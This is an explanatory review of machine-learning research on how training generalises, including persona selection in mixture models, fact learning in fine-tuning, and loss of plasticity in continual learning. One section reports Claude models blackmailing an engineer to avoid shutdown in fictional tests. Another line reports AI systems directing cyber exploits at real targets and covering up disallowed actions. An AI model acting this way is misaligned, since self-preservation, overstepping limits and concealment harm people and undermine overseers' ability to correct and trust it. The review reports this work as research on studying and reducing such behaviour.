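Training a network that already contains several characters might change which one appears without changing the characters themselves. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, then built small language models that behave this way.

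Suppose a model answers each prompt x by picking one of N policies at random and following it. The probability of an answer y is then

π_w(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x)

where πᵢ(y|x) is the probability that policy i gives that answer, and wᵢ is the chance of picking that policy. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks. The average reward for the whole model is r̄ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ.

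Now suppose reinforcement learning can change the weights w but not the policies themselves. To keep the weights positive and make them sum to one, Barzdukas and colleagues write wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ) and let training adjust the scores η. Moving the scores in the direction that raises r̄ fastest gives

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A policy's score therefore rises if it earns more than the current average and falls if it earns less. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, unless all the rewards are equal, the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward goes to zero as training continues. Under the same condition, they also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead, because its score changes faster.

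These equations have no term for behaviour outside the training tasks, so a policy that earns the highest reward in training comes to dominate even if it is useless on all other tasks.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested this with two invented characters, Alice and Bob. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice question. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on an equal mixture of both characters' replies. Each reply began with the character's name, so the researchers could see whose policy the model was following. After this stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest.

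They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Suppose Alice is right 60% of the time. Then r is 0.6 for Alice and 0 for Bob, who always refuses, and r̄ starts at 0.3. Alice's score initially rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. In the experiment, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to 0.

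The questions were identical under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. It had also gained little ability on label A, since the original Gemma model scored about 0.65 before any of this training. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect, as Bob took over and accuracy on label A collapsed.

The pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights. It held when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, and mostly held when the characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. In a larger version with six labels and twenty policies, training on three labels raised accuracy on them to roughly 60% and reduced it to zero on the other three. In another version, with years as labels, each round of training on a new year fixed the failure for that year, but the model still failed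 on the next one.

Barzdukas and colleagues built all these models to fail. The experiments show that training can damage performance on other tasks simply by selecting a policy the model already has, but they don't show that ordinary language models contain such neatly separated policies. The mechanism would help to explain how training with a single number per answer could bring out a persona in o3-mini. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent acquired its habit of running right during training.

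### Familiar questions with a changed answer

A model can also carry over a habit that nobody deliberately trained. If someone turns on a stove with soup on it, the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it keeps cooling, but the mention of a stove still suggests "warmer". In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models everyday questions like these, many of them in pairs where changing one word changed the right answer.

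The people chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2, 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 61% for the smaller Gemma 4 12B. Questions that were hard for the people tended to be hard for the models too. For example, people were right 88% of the time when an action had its usual effect, but 70% of the time when a small change meant that it would not. Gemma 4 12B strongly favoured the right answer on the unaltered questions, but on average slightly favoured the wrong one on the altered questions.

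People make these errors too, and stronger models make fewer of them. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with more capable models, so its current systems would probably score above 87%.

Psychologists call a related habit "mental set", which means persisting with a method that worked on earlier problems when an easier method becomes available. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, looked for it in GPT-4o and two Llama models with sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. The quick way is to notice that 7 appears on both sides and add 5 and 9. If sums that needed the long method had made the models stick with it, their performance on later, easier sums should have suffered. The earlier sums usually improved accuracy and made no difference to the number of steps in correct solutions. The study used only six sums of each type, too few to settle much, but it offers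 little support for the idea that the models stuck with the long method.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence of a habit. In its maze experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to find its way through mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the shortest route, 75% were towards the key. The Keys and Chests agents had learned to collect keys through the rewards in that game, whereas this model's tendency to do so presumably came from pretraining. The detours did little harm, as the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

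### Facts that stay where training put them

Language models can learn a fact from fine-tuning and still fail to use it in another form. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the model reads the information in its prompt and its weights don't change.

One experiment used sentences about invented celebrities. For some celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description, as in a statement that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Others appeared in both orders. The test gave a description of a celebrity from the first group and four names to choose from. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, was almost always right when its prompt contained the whole training set, but almost always wrong when it had instead been fine-tuned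 on the same sentences.

Guessing would have given about 25%, so lack of knowledge alone does not explain the fine-tuned model's result. In training, only the names of celebrities in the second group had appeared at the end of a sentence, and the model always favoured those names, whatever the description. It failed to generalise the facts to the reversed form, but overgeneralised the pattern of completing sentences with certain names.

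Lampinen and colleagues used invented facts that could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data. In other tests, they replaced ordinary words with nonsense, producing statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. It also did better on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements.

Fine-tuning generalised better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of animals and objects, disguised its words and spread its facts over 2,200 short documents. The fine-tuned model now did better than chance on reversed facts. It may have reached them indirectly. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has another reason to associate eagles with birds. Both methods struggled with categories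 that had only one fact in the training data.

To narrow the gap, the researchers put the training data in the model's prompt, asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often did better than in-context learning. The model was therefore able to draw these inferences, but had not done so through ordinary fine-tuning.

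Some apparent generalisation may only bring out knowledge a model already had. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to give the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Of 379 terms that were missing from the training set and that the models had previously got wrong, they gave correct identifiers for only 5.8% after fine-tuning. They were much more likely to succeed on terms whose identifiers they had occasionally produced before fine-tuning, when the researchers sampled their answers with a lot of randomness.

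### Training on cases and training on reasons

Developers want good behaviour to spread beyond the training examples, and whether it does also depends on what those examples teach. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on the unethical behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models in fictional tests. The tests give the model a goal, tools and an opportunity to pursue the goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

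Training on similar situations, the obvious remedy, helped surprisingly little. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of these situations and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses, all of which avoided the unethical option. They then prompted the model to think about ethics while it wrote the training responses, and removed that prompt before training. The responses still ended in good behaviour, but more of them explained why. In a third approach, a user, rather than the model, faced the ethical problem and asked for advice. The model gave a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

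| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

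The advice data worked as well as the best test-like data with about 1/28 of the text, even though giving advice in a chat looks much less like the test. The quality of the answers mattered greatly, and the rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

A low score on tests that resemble the training data could hide problems elsewhere, so the researchers also ran a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either amount of test-like data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had been trained on the test-like situations and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

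Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure arose because Claude's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when given tools and a dramatic plot, the model drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail, in one experiment from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but the researchers don't claim it would last through training that rewards bad behaviour.

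The problem persists despite these successes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. It isn't clear from these incidents alone whether good training failed to carry over or other training taught the wrong lesson. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, therefore investigates the causes of such incidents and also wants to anticipate how training will shape later behaviour.

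The evidence is more encouraging for failures that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers had already identified these failures, and developers also have to worry about ones that no test covers.

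### Predicting how far a lesson will spread

The character explanation suggests a way to predict how far a trained behaviour will spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained two models on four behaviours under different system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The further a prompt took the model from its default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions, the less the new behaviour spread. For example, training a model to flatter people while it plays a pirate should affect its ordinary conversations less than training it to flatter people in its default persona.

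Changing the distance also changed the spread, so the relation between them is more than a coincidence. A training method that preserved the model's default behaviour kept unwanted habits confined and reduced cheating for reward while keeping the gains in accuracy. But the distance predicts only which of several training contexts will produce the widest spread, not how wide it will be. The experiments also don't show whether the relation holds for contexts other than a fixed system prompt.

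A model's internal activity can also help predict misalignment. Zhang and colleagues recorded how a model represented each test question before fine-tuning, and used this to predict 20–50% of the variation across questions in how harmful its answers would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" component sometimes became more active before the model's sampled answers showed any misalignment. Monitoring this component could give developers an early warning, but only after training has started.

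*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting unintended behaviours from the training data alone, before any fine-tuning. In one test on a Qwen model, the method predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, while searches of the data for suspicious words or meanings predicted 0%. The actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%, so the method correctly predicted a side effect but underestimated its rate by almost two thirds. For a different Qwen model, the prediction took about 18% of the computing time of fine-tuning in one test and 27% in another, so the method could serve as a quick first check.

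Even a good forecast for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned copies of a model from different points in its pretraining on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. A developer who changes the underlying model therefore has to test the fine-tuning again, even if the data stay the same.

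## Experiments that train a network on one task after another

Around 2000, psychologists found that small neural networks learned examples added late in training less well than the original ones. Later studies of modern networks suggested the same, but some used only a few tasks, and others used reinforcement learning, where performance can decline for several reasons. Dohare and colleagues wanted a clearer demonstration, so they trained networks on thousands of ordinary classification tasks in a row.

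### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare and colleagues' main test, Continual ImageNet, uses 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task is to tell two classes apart, for example cats from houses in the first task and stop signs from school buses in the second. The network makes 250 passes through 1,200 training images, then classifies 200 test images of the same two classes. It keeps its weights for the next task, except those in the output layer, which the experimenters reset. They ran each setting 30 times with different sequences of tasks.

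*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the study, reports that the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. A linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, is about as accurate as the network was by then. The network could still learn to tell two classes apart, but its extra layers no longer gave it an advantage.

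The step size, which sets how far each update moves the weights, affected when the decline began. With the largest step size shown, accuracy was highest on the first two tasks and eventually fell below the linear model's. With smaller step sizes, accuracy rose before it fell. One of the researchers independently reproduced the experiment to check that a programming error had not caused the drop.

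A test that needed less computation let the researchers vary the conditions more widely. It used MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels in the same way for every image, so the network had to learn the digits again. Across 800 such tasks, accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. The decline was worst in small networks, but even one with 10,000 units per layer declined somewhat. Accuracy also fell when the shuffling changed only once every million images.

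In the third test, the network learned to recognise five classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, then ten, and so on up to 100, with all the earlier images still in the training data. The task gets harder as classes are added, so the researchers compared the network with fresh ones trained on the same classes. The old network did better up to about 40 classes because its earlier learning helped, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

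Finally, the researchers tested a simulated ant-like robot that earned reward for moving forwards efficiently. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, so the robot had to adapt its walk. When trained with PPO, the algorithm also used for the CoinRun agents, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse.

The failure also occurred when the friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Experimenters typically stop at about 3 million steps, so they could easily miss such a collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to a combination of forgetting how to walk and loss of plasticity, which kept the agent from relearning.

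### Changes inside the network

On Continual ImageNet, the 2,000th task is as hard as the first, and the network learns it by the same procedure. Only the starting weights differ, so they must cause the loss of adaptability. Researchers mainly track three measurements.

The first is the share of dormant units. A unit is one of the small calculators that make up a layer, and its activity is the number it passes on. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give unit i in a layer of H units the score

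sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|)

where hᵢ(x) is the unit's activity on input x, and E is the average over inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose the four units in a layer have average activities of 3.9, 2, 2 and 0.1. The layer's average is 2, so the last unit scores 0.05 and is dormant if τ is 0.1.

Other definitions of dormancy can give different counts. On the shuffled digits, Dohare and colleagues counted only "dead" units, whose activity was zero on all 2,000 sample images. For CIFAR-100, they counted units active less than 1% of the time. A unit that responds strongly to one image in 200 is dormant by the CIFAR-100 definition, but may not be dormant by Sokar and colleagues' formula.

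The second measurement is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs. The third is the effective rank of a layer's outputs, which indicates how many units' worth of distinct information the layer provides. To calculate it, researchers put the outputs in a matrix with a row for each example and a column for each unit. The matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, give the strength of the outputs along independent directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the effective rank is

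exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

If four directions are equally strong, each share is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so most of the units are nearly redundant.

On the shuffled digits, the average weight grew and the effective rank fell as learning declined, and up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. A dead unit in the first layer could never recover. The robot's network showed a similar pattern, and most of its units became dormant.

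Dohare and colleagues then tested how common training methods affected the decline. Weight decay (the paper calls it L2 regularisation) shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Dropout switches off random units during training, and online normalisation keeps each layer's outputs within a standard range. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the size of each weight's updates according to its recent gradients (the direction and amount of change that training calculates for it).

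| Training method | Accuracy on shuffled digits | Dead units | Average weight size | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Rises, then falls steadily | Increase | Grows | Falls |
| Weight decay | Falls less | Increase | Stops growing | Falls |
| Dropout | Falls more | Similar to plain training | Grows | Similar to plain training |
| Online normalisation | Higher than plain training at first, lower later | Fewer at first, more later | Grows | Higher at first, lower later |
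| Adam | Falls drastically | Rise early to about 60% | Grows | Falls sharply early on |

Several methods that help in a single round of training did harm over hundreds of rounds. Adam's default settings are part of its problem. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a measure of their usual size, which it updates more slowly. When the task changes and a gradient suddenly becomes large, the measure lags and the weights jump. Updating both at the same rate made the robot's failure less severe but didn't prevent it.

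Weight decay helped in most of the tests, and on Continual ImageNet it kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks. However, the CIFAR-100 network already used weight decay and still fell behind, and the robot needed so much of it that the agent got stuck with a mediocre walk.

None of the three measurements fully accounts for the decline. Dropout made learning worse, although none of them was noticeably worse than with plain training. Shrink and perturb, which combines weight decay with small random changes to the weights, almost eliminated the decline on the shuffled digits, even though the effective rank was lower than with plain training. A low effective rank may therefore be a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a network has stopped learning well.

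### Agents that depend on their own early data

The robot failed on an unchanging floor because a reinforcement learning agent's training data change even when its environment does not. As the agent's behaviour changes, it encounters different situations. Many agents also learn to predict future reward using training targets that they calculate partly from their own current predictions, so the targets change as the agent learns.

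Sokar and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of change. They first trained a network to classify photographs. The number of dormant units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. They then trained game-playing agents on a fixed set of recorded games, so the inputs no longer changed, but dormant units still accumulated. The number fell when they also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, which suggests that moving targets are the main cause in these agents.

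Units that became dormant tended to stay that way, and removing them did not affect the agent's performance. But they made it harder for the network to learn something new. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a better agent, its performance got worse as training went on, while a fresh network given the same training kept improving.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that harms later learning. In an extreme case, the researchers had a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its network on them 100,000 times. They then resumed normal training, with one update for each new step. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered.

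Nobody would train an agent like that in practice, but nine updates per step were enough to make an agent perform poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave this agent's stored data to a new agent with the same design, which quickly approached the best possible performance. This showed that the agent had collected good enough data but its network could no longer learn from them.

In ordinary use, the two problems reinforce each other. An agent that learns badly behaves badly, and so collects worse data to learn from, whereas a network that classifies photographs gets the same images however badly it performs. Reusing stored experience can add to the agent's problem, because the agent trains on its earliest data more often than on its latest.

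Overfitting to early data may not be the underlying cause. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have moved away from this explanation towards measurable changes such as dead units, growing weights and falling rank. Nikishin and colleagues' experiment with the fresh agent fits either explanation, because it shows that the problem is in the old network but not what is wrong there. Their finding that periodically resetting part of the network helped also fits both.

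### When the tasks change gradually

Most of these classification tests replace one task with an unrelated one overnight. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) asked how much of the decline comes from that abruptness. They kept the tasks the same but inserted 50 intermediate steps between each task and the next, using three methods:

- **Blending the labels.** For tasks that give the same images new random labels, the old label fades into an equal mixture of all labels, and the new label then emerges from that mixture. With ten classes, a quarter of the way through the change, the target is 55% the old label and 5% each of the others.
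- **Blending the images.** For shuffled pixels, each image is a weighted average of its old and new versions.
- **Mixing the data.** The training set starts with examples from the old task only, and the share from the new task grows at each step. This works for any pair of tasks.

Liu and Mou used four kinds of task, two with images and two with text. The network can only memorise in the "random labels" and "random text" tasks, so Liu and Mou measured how well it fitted its training data. The other two tasks have patterns to learn, so for those they measured its performance on new examples. The text scores measure how many words and word pairs match the correct answer.

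| Task | Abrupt changes | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for MNIST digits | Accuracy falls from 100% to chance after 50 tasks | Minor loss after task 35 |
| Random text to match with other random text | Score declines | Mixing the data preserves learning best of all the methods compared |
| Shuffled pixels in handwritten characters | Accuracy falls by about 10% over 100 tasks | Highest accuracy of all the methods compared |
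| A letter cipher that changes with each task | Score falls to 20% after 50 tasks | Score stays high |

Smaller steps worked better. In the random-label test, performance dropped after about 20 tasks when the change was abrupt. A single halfway step helped somewhat, and 50 steps kept accuracy nearly perfect throughout. Smaller steps also left fewer units dormant. Only step size varied in this comparison, so it is good evidence that abruptness matters.

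However, blending labels may exaggerate the benefit. Halfway through, every image has the same target, an equal mixture of all labels, so the network has to unlearn the old answers before it learns the new ones. This might act as a partial reset, which few real-world changes provide. Mixing the data is more realistic, and it also preserved the network's ability to learn.

Liu and Mou explain the results by comparing the loss to a landscape. Each possible setting of the weights is a place, and the loss is its height. Training moves the weights downhill until they settle at the bottom of a basin. An abrupt change of task replaces the landscape and may leave the weights in a poor spot, but if the basin moves only a little, training can move the weights along with it.

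To make this precise, let f(x) be the loss when the weights are x, and let x\* be the bottom of a basin of radius r. After a small change of task, the loss becomes g(x) = f(Wx), where the matrix W stretches or turns the landscape only slightly. The bottom moves to W⁻¹x\*. The argument then has four steps:

1. If the basin is smooth and bowl-shaped, training with small enough steps reaches the bottom from anywhere inside it.
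2. Suppose that, before the change, training has brought the weights to within c(1 − ε) of x\*, where c is smaller than r and ε limits how far W may depart from no change at all.
3. The change moves the bottom by at most ε‖x\*‖, where ‖x\*‖ is the distance of x\* from zero. If ε = (r − c)/(r − c + ‖x\*‖), that limit equals (r − c)(1 − ε).
4. The weights are then at most c(1 − ε) + (r − c)(1 − ε) = r(1 − ε) from the new bottom. The new basin has this radius, so the weights are still inside it, and training brings them to the new bottom.

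For example, let r be 1, c be 0.5 and ‖x\*‖ be 9.5, so ε is 0.05. The weights start within 0.475 of the old bottom, and the bottom moves by no more than 0.475, so the weights are then within 0.95 of the new bottom, just inside the new basin. If the bottom had moved by 3, they would have been outside.

Repeating the argument covers a large change made in many small steps, but the guaranteed radius shrinks a little each time, so later steps may have to be smaller. The theorem also assumes that each new loss landscape is a slightly distorted copy of the last, with an equally low minimum. Real tasks need not meet this assumption, because some are harder than others. Liu and Mou acknowledge that real loss landscapes may not be smooth and bowl-shaped in the way the proof requires. The theorem gives conditions under which a network can keep learning, but it doesn't explain why damage builds up over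 many abrupt changes.

### How realistic the tests are

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* sorts five common tests by what changes between tasks. Three, including Continual ImageNet and the shuffled digits, change the images. The other two assign new random labels to the same images, an extreme form of concept drift with no pattern to learn. Researchers still rely on such tests. *SingularClip* (2026), for example, evaluates its remedy on five continual learning tasks, including Continual ImageNet and shuffled digits.

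Liu and Mou argue that the world rarely changes as abruptly as the tasks in these experiments. The word "sick" came to mean "cool" while people still used it to mean "ill", so a model learning from current text would see both uses at once. Traffic in a growing city also changes gradually. But some changes are abrupt, such as a new speed limit, a delivery service's launch in another country or a robot's move to another building.

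The way engineers collect data can make an abrupt change more gradual. Under Keeta's three-day retraining schedule, for example, each round after a new traffic law would replace about 5% of the training orders with new ones, much like Liu and Mou's method of mixing the data. If each round started from the previous weights, the change would reach the network in about 20 small steps.

Gradual change doesn't always prevent the problem. Dohare and colleagues also tested a small network on a stream of data in which one input at a time flipped between 0 and 1, with long stretches between flips. With all six types of unit they tried, the network's error fell at first and then rose. The network had only five hidden units and had to approximate a target produced by a network with 100, so it could never settle on one good solution, which may make the test harsher than most real uses. Still, this result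 and the robot's collapse on an unchanging floor show that a stable or slowly changing environment doesn't guarantee that a network keeps learning.

Loss of plasticity also depends on how many times the task changes. Dohare and colleagues expect little loss when a network learns only a few tasks, as in ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. The early advantage of their CIFAR-100 network is consistent with this expectation.

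### A two-task case from cosmology

Earlier training can hinder learning after a single change of task if a pattern the network has learned means something different in the new task. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, studied networks that estimate properties of the universe from how matter clumps at different scales. They pretrained networks on 22,000 simulations of the standard model of cosmology, in which neutrinos (very light particles) have no mass. They then fine-tuned these networks on at most 1,400 simulations in which neutrinos have mass, and compared them with networks trained only on the second set.

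Pretraining usually helped. With one summary of the data, the pretrained networks needed almost ten times fewer new simulations to reach the same total error. But with a second summary, which is much more sensitive to neutrino mass, pretraining made the networks worse at estimating both neutrino mass and σ₈, a measure of how strongly matter clumps. Researchers call this harm from pretraining negative transfer.

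σ₈ and neutrino mass both affect clumping at small scales, so their effects are hard to tell apart. In the first set of simulations, small-scale clumping was a reliable indicator of σ₈. In the second, massive neutrinos also reduced this clumping, so a network that kept inferring σ₈ from it in the same way would be wrong. Krishnaraj and colleagues examined which scales influenced the network's estimates before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the network used small-scale clumping to estimate neutrino mass, and the effect of that clumping on its σ₈ estimate had reversed. It also relied more on larger scales to estimate σ₈.

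This is overgeneralisation, though it is easy to confuse with loss of plasticity because it slows later learning. These networks had been through only one change, and they learned most of the new task faster than fresh ones did. The harm was limited to the quantities whose clues had changed meaning, and it was greatest when there were few new simulations to correct the old interpretation. Freezing the pretrained weights and training only a new final part made the results worse. With more than about 100 new simulations, those networks had a higher total error than networks that had never been trained on the standard model.

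## Experiments on language models after very long training

A network that is pretrained and then fine-tuned has only a few tasks over which to lose plasticity, but a language model's first task, pretraining, is enormous. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or almost 1,900 tokens per weight. That is over 90 times the ratio that gives the best performance for a fixed computing budget. Developers accept the extra cost because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one of similar quality.

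### Longer pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether such long pretraining makes later training less effective. They used published checkpoints (copies saved at different points in pretraining) of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, using the same set of conversations and the learning rate that worked best for that checkpoint.

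Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the one with 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, and did worse on other tests of reasoning and common sense. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no benefit after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

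The damage depended on the task and model size. When the checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores, while results on some language tests got worse. OLMo models with seven billion weights, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, showed no overtraining effect.

The published checkpoints all came from one training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in amount of training. To avoid this problem, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run.

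They then added random noise to the finished weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ stands for the weights, Σ describes how widely the weights varied before training began, and γ sets the strength of the noise. The damage from the noise was measured by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, an effect called progressive sensitivity.

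Overtraining occurs when the damage from added noise grows faster than the model improves. Suppose a model's perplexity at four checkpoints is 30, 27, 25 and 24, and noise adds 2, 3, 6 and 10. The noisy models have perplexities of 32, 30, 31 and 34, which form a U-shaped curve when plotted against the amount of pretraining, even though the original model improved at every checkpoint. In the experiments, the curve turned upwards earlier when the noise was stronger.

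Fine-tuning also changes the weights, though less randomly, and it produced the same pattern at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate protects the model's existing abilities but may leave it worse at the new task. For each of six fine-tuning tasks, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best performance on that task at each checkpoint. With enough pretraining, the models still got worse at predicting the original web text in four of the six tasks, and worse at the new task itself in two.

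### More forgetting or less learning

Only the two tasks that the small models learned less well are clear cases of lost plasticity. Worse predictions of the original web text are forgetting, as are OLMo-1B's lower scores on science questions after training on conversations. Researchers disagree about whether to call catastrophic overtraining a loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat the two as the same, but *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes overtrained models as more plastic, because they learn new features and lose old ones more easily.

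Rofin and colleagues blame the falling learning rate rather than the number of tokens alone. Their explanation relies on sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. In simple networks trained at a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay near it. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit, so training can settle in a narrower valley, where a fine-tuning step of a given size does more damage.

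Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. They fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the run. Sharpness was flat while the learning rate was steady, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall, and forgetting increased at the same point. If the number of tokens were the only cause, forgetting should have grown throughout. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Results from Springer and colleagues' small models suggest that the final learning rate isn't the whole explanation, since it was zero in every run and sensitivity still grew with more training. However, the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates.

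*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining did less harm to OLMo-1B checkpoints when the training objective changed gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning than when it switched abruptly. Mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also reduced the harm. Liu and Mou's small networks likewise kept learning better when their tasks changed gradually.

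### Eight languages in rotation

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra designed a more direct test of whether language models become slower to learn. They trained models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then started again with English. The longest runs went through this cycle 48 times.

After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is not closely related to any of the eight languages. They recorded the copy's loss on other Vietnamese text throughout this training, then discarded the copy. They measured plasticity as the area under this loss curve, so a smaller area means the model learned Vietnamese faster or better.

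The experiments covered eight model sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers. At first, training on other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. The 53-million-weight model reduced its area by 0.5% from its level after the first cycle, and the largest model by more than 1.5%. All the models eventually got worse. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, while the 83-million-weight model declined only after the seventh.

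These changes are small. A 1% larger area means that the average loss during the Vietnamese training was 1% higher. Much of that loss could never be removed, because no model can predict every word, so the decline would be larger as a share of the removable loss. Still, the effect was weak enough that differences between the languages could hide it. For example, models did consistently better on Vietnamese just after English than just after Japanese. To locate the turning points, the researchers had to smooth the curves and compare only results that followed languages that helped about equally.

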